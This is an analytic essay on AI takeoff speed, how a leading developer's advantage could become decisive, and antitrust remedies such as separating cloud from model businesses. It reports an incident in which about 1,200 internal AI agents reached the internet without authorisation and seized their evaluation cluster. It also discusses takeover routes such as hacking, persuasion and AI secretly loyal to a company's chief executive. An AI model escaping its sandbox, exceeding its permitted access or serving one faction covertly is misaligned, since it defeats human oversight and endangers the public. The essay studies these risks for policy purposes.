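| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten |

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The software feedback loop, in which AI improves algorithms, has the shortest delay but is the least likely to accelerate. Doubling the research effort put into algorithms may not double their efficiency. Robots that can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, would roughly double output for each doubling of input, and any improvement in their design would raise that ratio. Davidson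 and colleagues estimate about a 90 percent chance of eventual acceleration with all three loops running, leaving out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

They describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as AI and robots expand chip production, until effective compute doubles every few months or faster.
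- In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid surge and then stalls. Further acceleration has to wait for better chips and more factories, and it starts slowly.
- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and production, so progress continues without a noticeable pause.

The bumpy scenario has features of both fast and slow takeoff. The surge itself could be very fast, since a thousandfold gain in effective compute equals three years of progress at the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year. Years might then pass before the next surge, leaving time for a legal remedy if the leading developer's advantage were still reversible.

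Davidson and colleagues think Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would last minutes to days, is very unlikely because computing power is limited and models take months to train. In the takeoff model they cite, takeoff lasts months even under very aggressive assumptions.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI systems doing research would need chips to test their ideas, as human researchers do. If a developer had a million times as many ideas but could run only as many experiments as before, it might make little extra progress. This is the most serious technical objection to a software intelligence explosion.

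Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the objection in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the loop accelerates whenever r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips eventually caps research effort. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed human workforce, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Forethought uses a value of exactly 1, the boundary between these two cases.

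Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so a large shift in spending from staff to chips would suggest that the two are good substitutes. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. A second model counts the experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

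Two defensible models of the same 27 observations therefore give opposite answers. The pessimistic result is also weakened by missing data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing. This assumption determines how many large experiments each company could run, which is one of the two inputs the model compares. They acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments, but the gap shows how uncertain the input data are.

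The disagreement is largely about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve the methods. With better methods, AI researchers could get many more useful experiments from the same chips. Interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario also support this view. The researchers interviewed guessed that a tenfold cut in their computing power would slow them by only 40 percent. But they were estimating the effect of a cut on research as it is done now, not the effect of adding millions of AI researchers.

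Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much past algorithmic progress came from such algorithms. In their extreme example, capability levels off once computing power stops growing, even if algorithms keep improving. In that case, the worked example above, which assumes a fixed stock of chips, would greatly overstate how much better software could raise capability.

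Training data may also run short. Chan and colleagues project that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by training models on their own successful attempts. This method may suit AI research too, because a program can quickly measure whether a change made training more efficient. It suits biology less, because answers there often come from slow and expensive experiments.

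AI could therefore become very good at improving AI software while making slower progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the training process that are easy to test until the remaining parts limit further progress. For example, a component that runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

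Such a bottleneck could turn an explosion into a single jump, but the jump might still be large. Since most of Forethought's median surge comes from the initial speed-up, the most important question is whether the bottleneck appears before or after three years of progress, which existing data do not settle.

### How close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration

The leading AI developers say that AI already does a large share of their work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary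 of Chan and colleagues' paper, adds OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

Both companies report on themselves and have a commercial interest in appearing advanced. Their figures also measure how much work AI does, which may be a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but its staff estimated their own productivity gain at about four times. A wider survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Human researchers are also still better at some of the work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

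Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether gains of this size are enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- the returns to research, meaning how much software improves for a given increase in research effort
- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI
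- the increase in AI capability that comes from better software

AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1. Capability is measured here by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The first quantity is set at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is set at 6.5, based on how scores have risen with computing power. The second is the proportional increase in research productivity from each additional point on the index, which must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

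To estimate the actual gain, they spread the fourfold improvement that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9 percent per point. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

Both the 9 percent estimate and the threshold are uncertain. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and it applies to tasks done by people, who are only one input to research. That would put the true figure below 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The threshold could also be lower. The survey of the evidence by Cunningham and colleagues includes an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather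 than threefold. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below the estimated gain. The calculation is a useful guide to what developers should measure, but it offers little reassurance about the next few years.

In a paper from the same month, Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are likely approaching it. They use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

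This paper carries some weight because its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of modern AI. Tom Davidson, another co-author, also co-wrote both of the 2025 studies of intelligence explosions described above. Whitfill co-wrote the bottleneck study, the threshold calculation and the estimates of r. The literature is the work of a small group of people who share models and data, so agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

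Burtsev shows that a system just past the threshold accelerates so gently at first that it looks like ordinary progress. Heavy spending on chips and staff can also produce rapid progress without a self-sustaining loop. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to know how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

### A range for the length of the takeoff

There is no agreed measure of when AI "far exceeds" human experts, but a reasonable stand-in is three to six years of progress at the recent rate, starting from AI that already matches top researchers. Three years of progress would be another advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Six years of progress would mean a millionfold increase in effective compute. By one estimate Forethought cites, that is equivalent to having a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably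 more capable.

The takeoff could plausibly last from about four months to ten years. Forethought gives a 40 percent chance of three years' worth of AI progress in four months or less, and a much shorter takeoff is hard to believe because training takes time. If AI research assistants add little to the recent pace, the takeoff would last three to six years. It could stretch to ten if developers ran short of money, electricity or chips. The ten-year limit is less certain than the four-month one because no study cited here estimates it directly.

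Forethought's median values point to seven or eight months for the smaller of the two gains. Its 60 percent probability of three years of progress in one year is probably too high as an overall estimate of a fast takeoff, because it assumes full automation, no human delays and only a moderate shortage of computing power. But it also leaves out growth in chips, which would raise the probability. About even odds, once AI can do all of the research, seems more reasonable, but this is a judgement, and the evidence would support a much higher or lower figure.

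If the government sued on the first day of a ten-year takeoff, it could plausibly win a separation before the takeoff ended. The search case against Google took almost three years to reach trial, so a takeoff of seven or eight months would end long before a comparable case got that far.

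## How an AI lead grows and how long it takes to become power

A developer that enters a takeoff three months ahead of its closest rival might still be three months ahead when the takeoff ends, but if progress has sped up, its systems will be much more capable than its rival's. A decisive lead is one so large that rivals and governments can no longer check the company that holds it. The length of the window, W, depends on whether and when a lead becomes decisive. That depends partly on how fast the lead grows and partly on how long the company needs to turn better software into power.

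### What three months are worth

Suppose two developers have equal numbers of chips and make the same progress, but one is always three months behind the other. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, the leader has 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, times as much effective compute as the follower, and this ratio stays constant as long as the pace holds.

Acceleration changes this. In the earlier worked example, r is 1.2, λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes a month. On a fixed stock of chips, the growth law then makes the growth rate of software proportional to the sixth root of its level, because λ − β is 1/6. The path that satisfies this condition is

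software level = (9.2 / months left)^6

The starting level is 1, and "months left" means the time until the formula gives an infinite level, which is 9.2 months at the start. The growth rate along this path is 6 divided by the months left, so it rises in step with the sixth root of the level, as the law requires. The follower always has three more months left than the leader. Dividing one level by the other gives

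leader's advantage = ((months left + 3) / months left)^6

| Months left for the leader | Leader's software gain so far | Leader's advantage over the follower | Advantage in years of progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.1 times | 5.6 times | 0.75 |
| 6 | 13 times | 11 times | 1.1 |
| 3 | 800 times | 64 times | 1.8 |
| 1 | 600,000 times | about 4,000 times | 3.6 |

The follower is three months behind in every row. The advantage is already above 1.8 in the top row because software in the example starts out doubling every month, which is much faster than the recent pace.

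The bottom row is the least realistic, since it requires a 600,000-fold gain in about eight months. Ord's objection about generation time also applies here. If a new model still takes three months to train even as everything else improves, the follower is always one generation behind, and the leader's advantage is what one generation adds.

A surge that does not keep accelerating produces a smaller gap. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software progress becomes eight times as fast once AI replaces the human researchers. If progress stayed at that speed, the leader would make a year's worth of overall progress in three months and would be about ten times ahead by the time the follower began its own surge.

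Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that in one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. If it took four weeks, a three-month lead would be worth about three years of progress.

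These ratios measure effective compute. A tenfold advantage lets the leader run ten times as many copies of an equally capable system, or fewer copies of a better one, but the ratio doesn't measure how much power the company could gain by using them.

### What can narrow a lead

A ceiling on software gains could close the gap completely. Suppose software can improve at most a thousandfold, roughly as in Davidson and colleagues' bumpy scenario. On the accelerating path, the leader reaches the ceiling after 6.3 months, with about 70 times the follower's effective compute. The follower reaches it three months later, and if they have equal chips, the two companies are level again. During its short period of great superiority, the leader could break into a great many computer networks but could not build a chip factory.

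The arithmetic also assumes that each developer makes all its discoveries by itself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examines what happens when developers share some discoveries. He compares two developers that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only a little, and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

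Suppose the leader knows 30 things that the follower does not. If the follower learns ten new things a month, it is three months behind. If faster public research lets it learn 100 a month, the gap shrinks to nine days. Acceleration therefore widens a lead mainly to the extent that the leader's progress comes from its own secrets.

Secrets can also leak. Paul Christiano, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks security at the leading developers is too weak. If one of them built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, he sees a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. He raises this as a danger of slowing down, but a theft would also shorten the leader's lead. A thief who copied a finished model would start from where the leader was that day, but would still need enough chips to run the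 model and someone who knew how to improve it.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify them. This limits how far behind everyone else can fall, but the limit depends on how close the latest release is to the leader. At the recent pace, a published model six months behind the leader has about a third of the leader's effective compute. On the accelerating path, with three months left, the leader would have about 700 times as much effective compute as that model.

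Extra chips would increase the leader's lead if the leader had them, but could let a follower overtake it. With λ at 1, a follower with twice the leader's chips would move along the path twice as fast. From the start of the example, it would reach the end in 6.1 months instead of 12.2, ahead of the leader, which needs 9.2. Crowding among researchers would weaken both effects, but a large difference in chips could easily matter more than a three-month difference in software.

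### How close the leading developers are now

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another on the relevant capability trends for the last couple of years. She describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable. This roughly fits the arithmetic, since many customers would hardly notice a 1.8-fold advantage in effective compute.

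AI companies' products may be similar partly because a few months have not been long enough for any company to get far ahead, so the race may not stay close. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with a few months' lead when AI matches human researchers would quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. This could happen even if the companies kept up with one another as well as they do now.

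Public comparisons also mostly cover models that companies have released. A developer might keep its best system in-house to save chips for research, to protect its methods or to avoid selling an unsafe system. Rivals then couldn't study the system's answers or train their own models on them. Customers and regulators would still be comparing older products, which might look as close in ability as before.

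But Kokotajlo points out that a developer that hoards its innovations gives up revenue and may lose to competitors that sell theirs. How much this matters depends on takeoff speed. A well-funded company could probably get through an eight-month surge without selling new products. Over a six-year takeoff, it would have to keep paying for chips and electricity, and its investors would expect it to sell something.

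Cotra would like to require AI companies to sell any model they use internally. She is less keen on trying to keep several companies equally capable, because that would be hard to arrange precisely and a tighter race would leave each developer less time to make its systems safe. The second reason is a problem for anyone who hopes to use market structure to prevent a decisive lead, because close competition limits each company's power but may also make the technology more dangerous.

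### Could a slow takeoff produce a decisive lead?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff, which he described as a period like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for its holder to take over the world, whether or not the holder tried. This is a stronger condition than a decisive lead, which is a lead that rivals and governments cannot check. If his argument holds, one developer could therefore also gain a decisive lead in a soft takeoff.

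He argues from military history that for much of the past, a country 30 years ahead of its rivals in technology probably could not have conquered them all, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it could have. He infers that the lead needed for conquest shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If progress were 10 times as fast, 3 years would be enough, and if it were 100 times as fast, about 4 months. Technology companies often have leads of that size. A company might keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries, attracting the best staff and investors, and lobbying for rules that hold back its competitors.

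In his later review, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. If most progress comes from outside the company, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century. He concluded that whenever many organisations contribute to progress, a strong force automatically works against a decisive advantage.

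One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If a fixed stock of secret ideas is enough to dominate, the shrinking gap in time would not matter. Another reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up as much as the technology, so hoarding ideas would be easier than in earlier periods of rapid progress. Kokotajlo agreed that this would have some effect but did not know whether it would be enough to offset the automatic effect.

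He still thought a decisive advantage was possible if one corporation did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The figure is a guess, but one company's share of the research is the right quantity to watch. A slow takeoff is most dangerous when progress is gradual worldwide but a large part of it happens secretly inside one company.

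Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he did not think this plausible for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government, because it could use advanced AI to gain control of the government through lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagined that the company's AI systems had already taken over the company. Small groups have captured governments before, but they generally needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. The more important disagreement is whether AI would remove that need.

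### From better software to power

Income gives a rough idea of how far a company is from being able to take power. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, and no country earns more than a quarter. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's review, one reader proposed half of world output as an upper limit on what conquest would require, because an AI system that controlled more than that could probably win by direct military force. A company that began with 1 percent would have to double its share nearly six times to reach half. Even at one doubling a year, that would take almost six years, and governments would have plenty of time to notice.

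A company that wanted power sooner would need a route other than economic growth. Some routes need little beyond software and an internet connection. Copies of a very capable AI system could search for weaknesses in other organisations' computers, trade in financial markets, or write persuasive messages to millions of people. Cotra adds that AI could make market manipulation and fraud subtler and much more frequent. The developer could begin all of this within days of the system being ready, using data centres it already has.

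Hacking is the easiest of these to imagine, because AI systems have already done some of it. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents reached the internet without authorisation in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or want to seize control.

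Still, an attacker who can enter a network is far from governing a country. The victims can disconnect machines, restore backups and call the police. They can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses, as software developers already do, but this may not help much if the attacker has the only system good enough for the job. Cotra worries that people might have to rely on one company's AI to protect them from that same AI.

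Money and persuasion also have limits. A trading system can make a company rich quickly, but banks can freeze accounts, and the profits are useful only if other people accept them in exchange for chips, land or labour. A persuasive system can influence voters, but elections happen on fixed dates, so winning over a few senior officials might be faster. In each case, software could do most of the work, but the last step would still require people to cooperate.

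Routes that depend on physical force need more than software. In his lectures, Christiano lists drones, robots and new weapons among the advantages AI systems might have over humanity. Cotra considers it plausible that a company with exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could rapidly develop weapons that threatened the American military. Forethought expects AI research labour to compress decades of technological development into years or months, so the design work might be quick. Someone would then have to test the weapons, obtain materials and build enough of them to matter. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review pointed out that turning ideas into capability takes unusually few resources in software, but that a strategic threat eventually has to involve something besides software.

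A company could avoid building an army if the government's army came to depend on the company's AI. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to pay taxes, so they could not ignore all of them at once. Dean Ball, who leads an OpenAI team that studies the concentration of power, develops this point in *These Parchment Barriers*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He expects that autonomous machines may soon let a state use force without cooperative soldiers or police, and that it may be able to raise revenue from data centres instead of human labour.

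Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this could help a small group seize power. AI systems loyal to one person could replace human workers. In one of the paper's examples, a head of state has military AI put his or her commands first. A developer might be able to build in a similar loyalty during training. The danger is greatest in the military, where competition between countries could push commanders to adopt autonomous weapons before they had adequate safeguards. Even without such weapons, loyal AI systems in government offices could strengthen surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Cotra compares a government run on AI that secretly obeyed a company's chief executive to one staffed by foreign double agents.

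A company taking this route wouldn't need its own factories, and it could turn a technical lead into control very quickly once its systems were in place. But installing them takes time and requires the government's consent. Military and civilian agencies would have to buy the systems, connect them to sensitive networks and give them real authority. They would normally do this in stages, which would give someone the chance to object.

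### Whether a government would stop a company

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) that Forethought also published in its newsletter in November, gives the most specific probabilities. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Most of this risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total.

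Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Without those assumptions, the probabilities would be lower, but there would be other dangers. Christiano thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a takeover by AI itself would be roughly 50 percent. The Forethought estimates also come from intuition, combined with a simple model whose inputs are intuitions too. nonplus gives wide ranges for them, so the difference between 8 percent and 5 or 12 percent means little.

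The reasoning behind the low company figure is more useful than the figure. According to nonplus, a government would notice if one of its companies was gaining too much power and would have the means to intervene. This argument is strong because data centres are large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and a company's executives are subject to some country's laws. A government that feared for its survival could cut off the power or seize the buildings, and would not wait for an antitrust court.

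But each half of the argument has a weakness. A government can see that a company is growing rich, but it may not see how capable an unreleased system has become, because the company holds most of the evidence. The government may also lose some of its ability to act if it hands important work to the company's AI. Christiano argues in a lecture that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds when AI systems escape human control. A company that could hack, persuade and threaten would be hard to shut down for some of the same reasons.

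A government may also prefer using a powerful company to stopping it. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch considered partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide what values the best AI systems had and when anyone else could use them. The Forethought estimates support this concern, because an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company is one of the two largest routes. Such a leader would have little reason to let the Justice Department break up the company. The structure of the AI industry might therefore matter more than the 8 percent figure suggests, although the figure also overstates how much the government would support competition law.

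### A range for the window

The end of W is similar to what Kokotajlo calls a point of no return, an idea he now prefers to decisive strategic advantage. It may come well before anyone uses the lead. Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". They give no date for this, and the evidence does not support a precise one.

In a fast takeoff, W could be as short as about six months. That would leave time for the shortest plausible surge, about four months, followed by a few weeks of hacking or persuasion. The leader would also have to keep its work secret, software gains would have to continue without hitting a low ceiling, and a government would have to depend on the leader's systems already. It is possible for all three conditions to hold together, but that is a demanding requirement.

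A longer window is more likely because a company at the end of a surge would still need things that other people control, including chips from a few suppliers, electricity, customers and permission to operate. If progress had slowed, its competitors would be catching up. If the company needed robots, new factories or wide government use of its systems, several more years could pass.

In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how much time will pass between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance of less than three years and a 50 percent chance of less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, and a superintelligent system might be very good at organising its own adoption, but regulation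 could hold it back. These are one person's guesses. A company would not need its AI to do half of all knowledge work to gain control of a government, but it would need some important institutions to adopt its systems, and such institutions are rarely the quickest to change.

For a fast takeoff, a reasonable range for W is six months to five years, with one to three years more likely than either extreme. The upper limit allows for a surge of up to a year and roughly four years in which the leader still depends on others. For a slow takeoff, the range is about three years to well over ten, because rivals would have more time to copy ideas and the leader would find it harder to survive without selling its best products. It is also quite possible that no lead would ever become irreversible. W would then have no end, and a late remedy could still help.

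These ranges are judgements. The shorter end deserves more attention than its probability alone would suggest, because the window could close unnoticed. If a company secretly trained its AI to obey its chief executive, and the armed forces then adopted that AI, a court might still be able to order a separation after it had become impossible to enforce one.

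## Slow takeoff: how market structure shapes power

If takeoff lasts several years, an AI developer has to stay in business throughout. It needs customers or investors to pay for each new model, and each generation usually needs more chips than the last. Many developers rent those chips from a cloud company. If the cloud company also owns a developer, it has years to hold back that developer's rivals, and small advantages can add up.

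### How control of computing power becomes an advantage

Economists call the main danger foreclosure. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint on the AI supply chain, defines it as using control over a bottleneck input to deny rivals access. The denial can be partial. Narechania and Sitaraman call charging rivals high prices a price squeeze, and delivering late or refusing to deliver a supply squeeze.

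When chips are scarce, a cloud company loses little by refusing to serve a rival. Narechania and Sitaraman cite an estimate that large cloud companies can earn margins of about 30 percent. At that margin, a cloud company with idle chips would give up about $300 million in profit by refusing a rival developer's $1 billion order. If chips were scarce, it could rent the same capacity to other customers and lose almost nothing.

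The cloud company could also raise its prices for everyone. An outside developer would pay the increase to another company, while the in-house developer would pay it to its own parent. The cloud company could therefore follow a rule against price discrimination and still weaken a rival that had no cheaper supplier.

Moving to another cloud company is possible but difficult. Narechania and Sitaraman list multi-year contracts, fees for taking data out and systems that do not work together among the obstacles. The other large cloud companies also have their own AI businesses to protect. A developer could build its own data centres instead if it could raise the money, and a slow takeoff might give it enough time.

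A cloud company can also copy its customers' products. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source database. Investors may avoid markets where they expect a large platform to do this, and venture capitalists call such a market a "kill zone". The cloud company can also try to buy its rival. A developer that has run short of chips and money might have to accept an offer from the company that kept it short.

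There is little direct evidence that cloud companies have rationed chips to rival AI developers. Narechania and Sitaraman treat it as a likely risk, and their closest examples come from the chip layer. They cite a report that Nvidia preferred not to give large chip allocations to companies trying to compete with it. Nvidia had a clear motive, but the report does not prove that this was a general practice.

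### Four generations of rationing

An example shows how rationing could add up. Suppose a cloud company owns one AI developer and rents chips to a rival. The two developers start with equal computing power, and each releases a new model every year. The rival orders as many chips as its income allows. Each year, the cloud company blames a shortage and delivers 20 percent less than the rival ordered, while its own developer gets all the chips it wants.

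The result depends on how much income the rival loses when it has less computing power:

x(next year) = d × x(this year)^s

Here x is the rival's computing power as a share of the in-house developer's, and d is the share of the rival's order that the cloud company delivers, which is 0.8. The exponent s describes how strongly income depends on computing power. A rival with 64 percent of the in-house developer's computing power earns 64 percent as much income if s is 1, and 80 percent as much if s is 0.5. The table shows the rival's computing power in each generation, with and without a separation that takes effect after the second generation.

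| Generation | s = 1, no separation | s = 1, separation | s = 0.5, no separation | s = 0.5, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 51% | 64% | 68% | 85% |
| 4 | 41% | 64% | 66% | 92% |

When s is 1, each year's shortfall reduces the income that pays for the next year's chips, so the rival keeps falling further behind. When s is 0.5, the gap stops growing once the rival has about 64 percent of the in-house developer's computing power. In either case, investors who believed in the rival could soften the effect by covering its lost income.

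Separation removes the cloud company's reason to ration, so it fills the rival's orders in full. If s is 0.5, the rival recovers most of its lost ground within two generations. If s is 1, the rival stays at 64 percent because it can no longer afford to order as much as its competitor. Early separation is therefore most valuable where rationing does the most harm.

The technical gap is smaller than it may appear from the table. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as it has recently, a developer with 41 percent of its competitor's chips and equally good software is less than five months behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already about that close to one another. The loss of income is more serious, and a rival with fewer chips for experiments would probably fall behind in software as well.

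A long-term contract could undo the separation. A buyer of the in-house developer would want assured access to chips, and a court that wanted the sale to succeed might approve a contract that provided it. If the cloud company promised the developer first access to new chips for five years, then in a shortage the rival would still get 20 percent less than it ordered. Its computing power would match the columns without separation for as long as the contract lasted.

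Apple has gotten this kind of priority without owning its supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman report that TSMC, which makes Apple's chips, put Apple's orders ahead of some other customers' during shortages. Apple had also reportedly reserved all of TSMC's capacity for what were then its most advanced chips.

An order to separate would therefore have to deal with contracts as well as ownership. It could make the cloud company share any shortage among its customers in proportion to their orders, or it could limit how long a priority agreement lasts, much as Judge Mehta limited Google's default contracts to one year. But cloud companies find it easier to finance new data centres when customers commit for years, so a strict limit on contract length might reduce the supply of computing power for everyone.

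### The case for separating cloud from models

Narechania and Sitaraman want computing power to be more like electricity, a basic service that anyone can buy for any purpose. They would achieve this through a rule made in advance rather than through lawsuits. They expect a separated cloud company to work harder to improve its cloud services, and outside developers to invest more once their supplier is no longer their competitor. They point to the internet, where rules on separation and equal treatment kept network operators from controlling the applications on their networks.

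Separation is also easier to enforce than equal treatment. A regulator can usually find out whether a cloud company owns a developer. To check that the company treats all developers equally, it would have to audit prices and deliveries or wait for complaints. Narechania and Sitaraman note that customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on. The same fear may stop them from suing. This is a good argument for separation in a slow takeoff, because a regulator might otherwise have to watch thousands of transactions over many years.

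The AI Now Institute lists options that go beyond cloud and models, including barring large technology companies from owning energy companies and data centres, and barring foundation model developers from other AI markets. It also wants ex ante rules that forbid the largest cloud companies from favouring their own products, and closer scrutiny of partnerships.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary on AI's market structure, describes computing power as a technical advantage that quickly becomes a "strategic moat" through preferential access, bundling and long-term tie-ins. These practices are hard for outsiders to see, which is a reason to prefer a simple rule on ownership. But such a rule would still allow long-term tie-ins between separate companies.

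Supporters of separation also worry about political power. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that large companies can use their wealth to influence legislation, including laws unrelated to their business. Over a takeoff of six or ten years, a company that controlled a scarce layer would have time to turn its profits into this kind of influence.

### The case against early intervention

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives several reasons to leave the market for AI models alone. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two could. Railways are the standard example, because a second track costs a great deal and may add little. AI resembles a natural monopoly in that training a leading model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap.

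Goldstein and Salib reply that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib accept this but point out that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same price.

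They expect fast following to continue because training techniques keep improving. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends much less can still offer a model nearly as good.

User data might also have created a monopoly, because the developer of a popular model could collect more data, improve the model faster and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters much less now that developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successful attempts. Developers need good problems and a reliable way to check the answers, and they can produce both without many users.

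If AI did become concentrated, they would still recommend "nothing, at least for now". They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is strongest when companies face real competition but can still profit from their inventions. In their view, a few leading developers with fast followers close behind may be near that balance.

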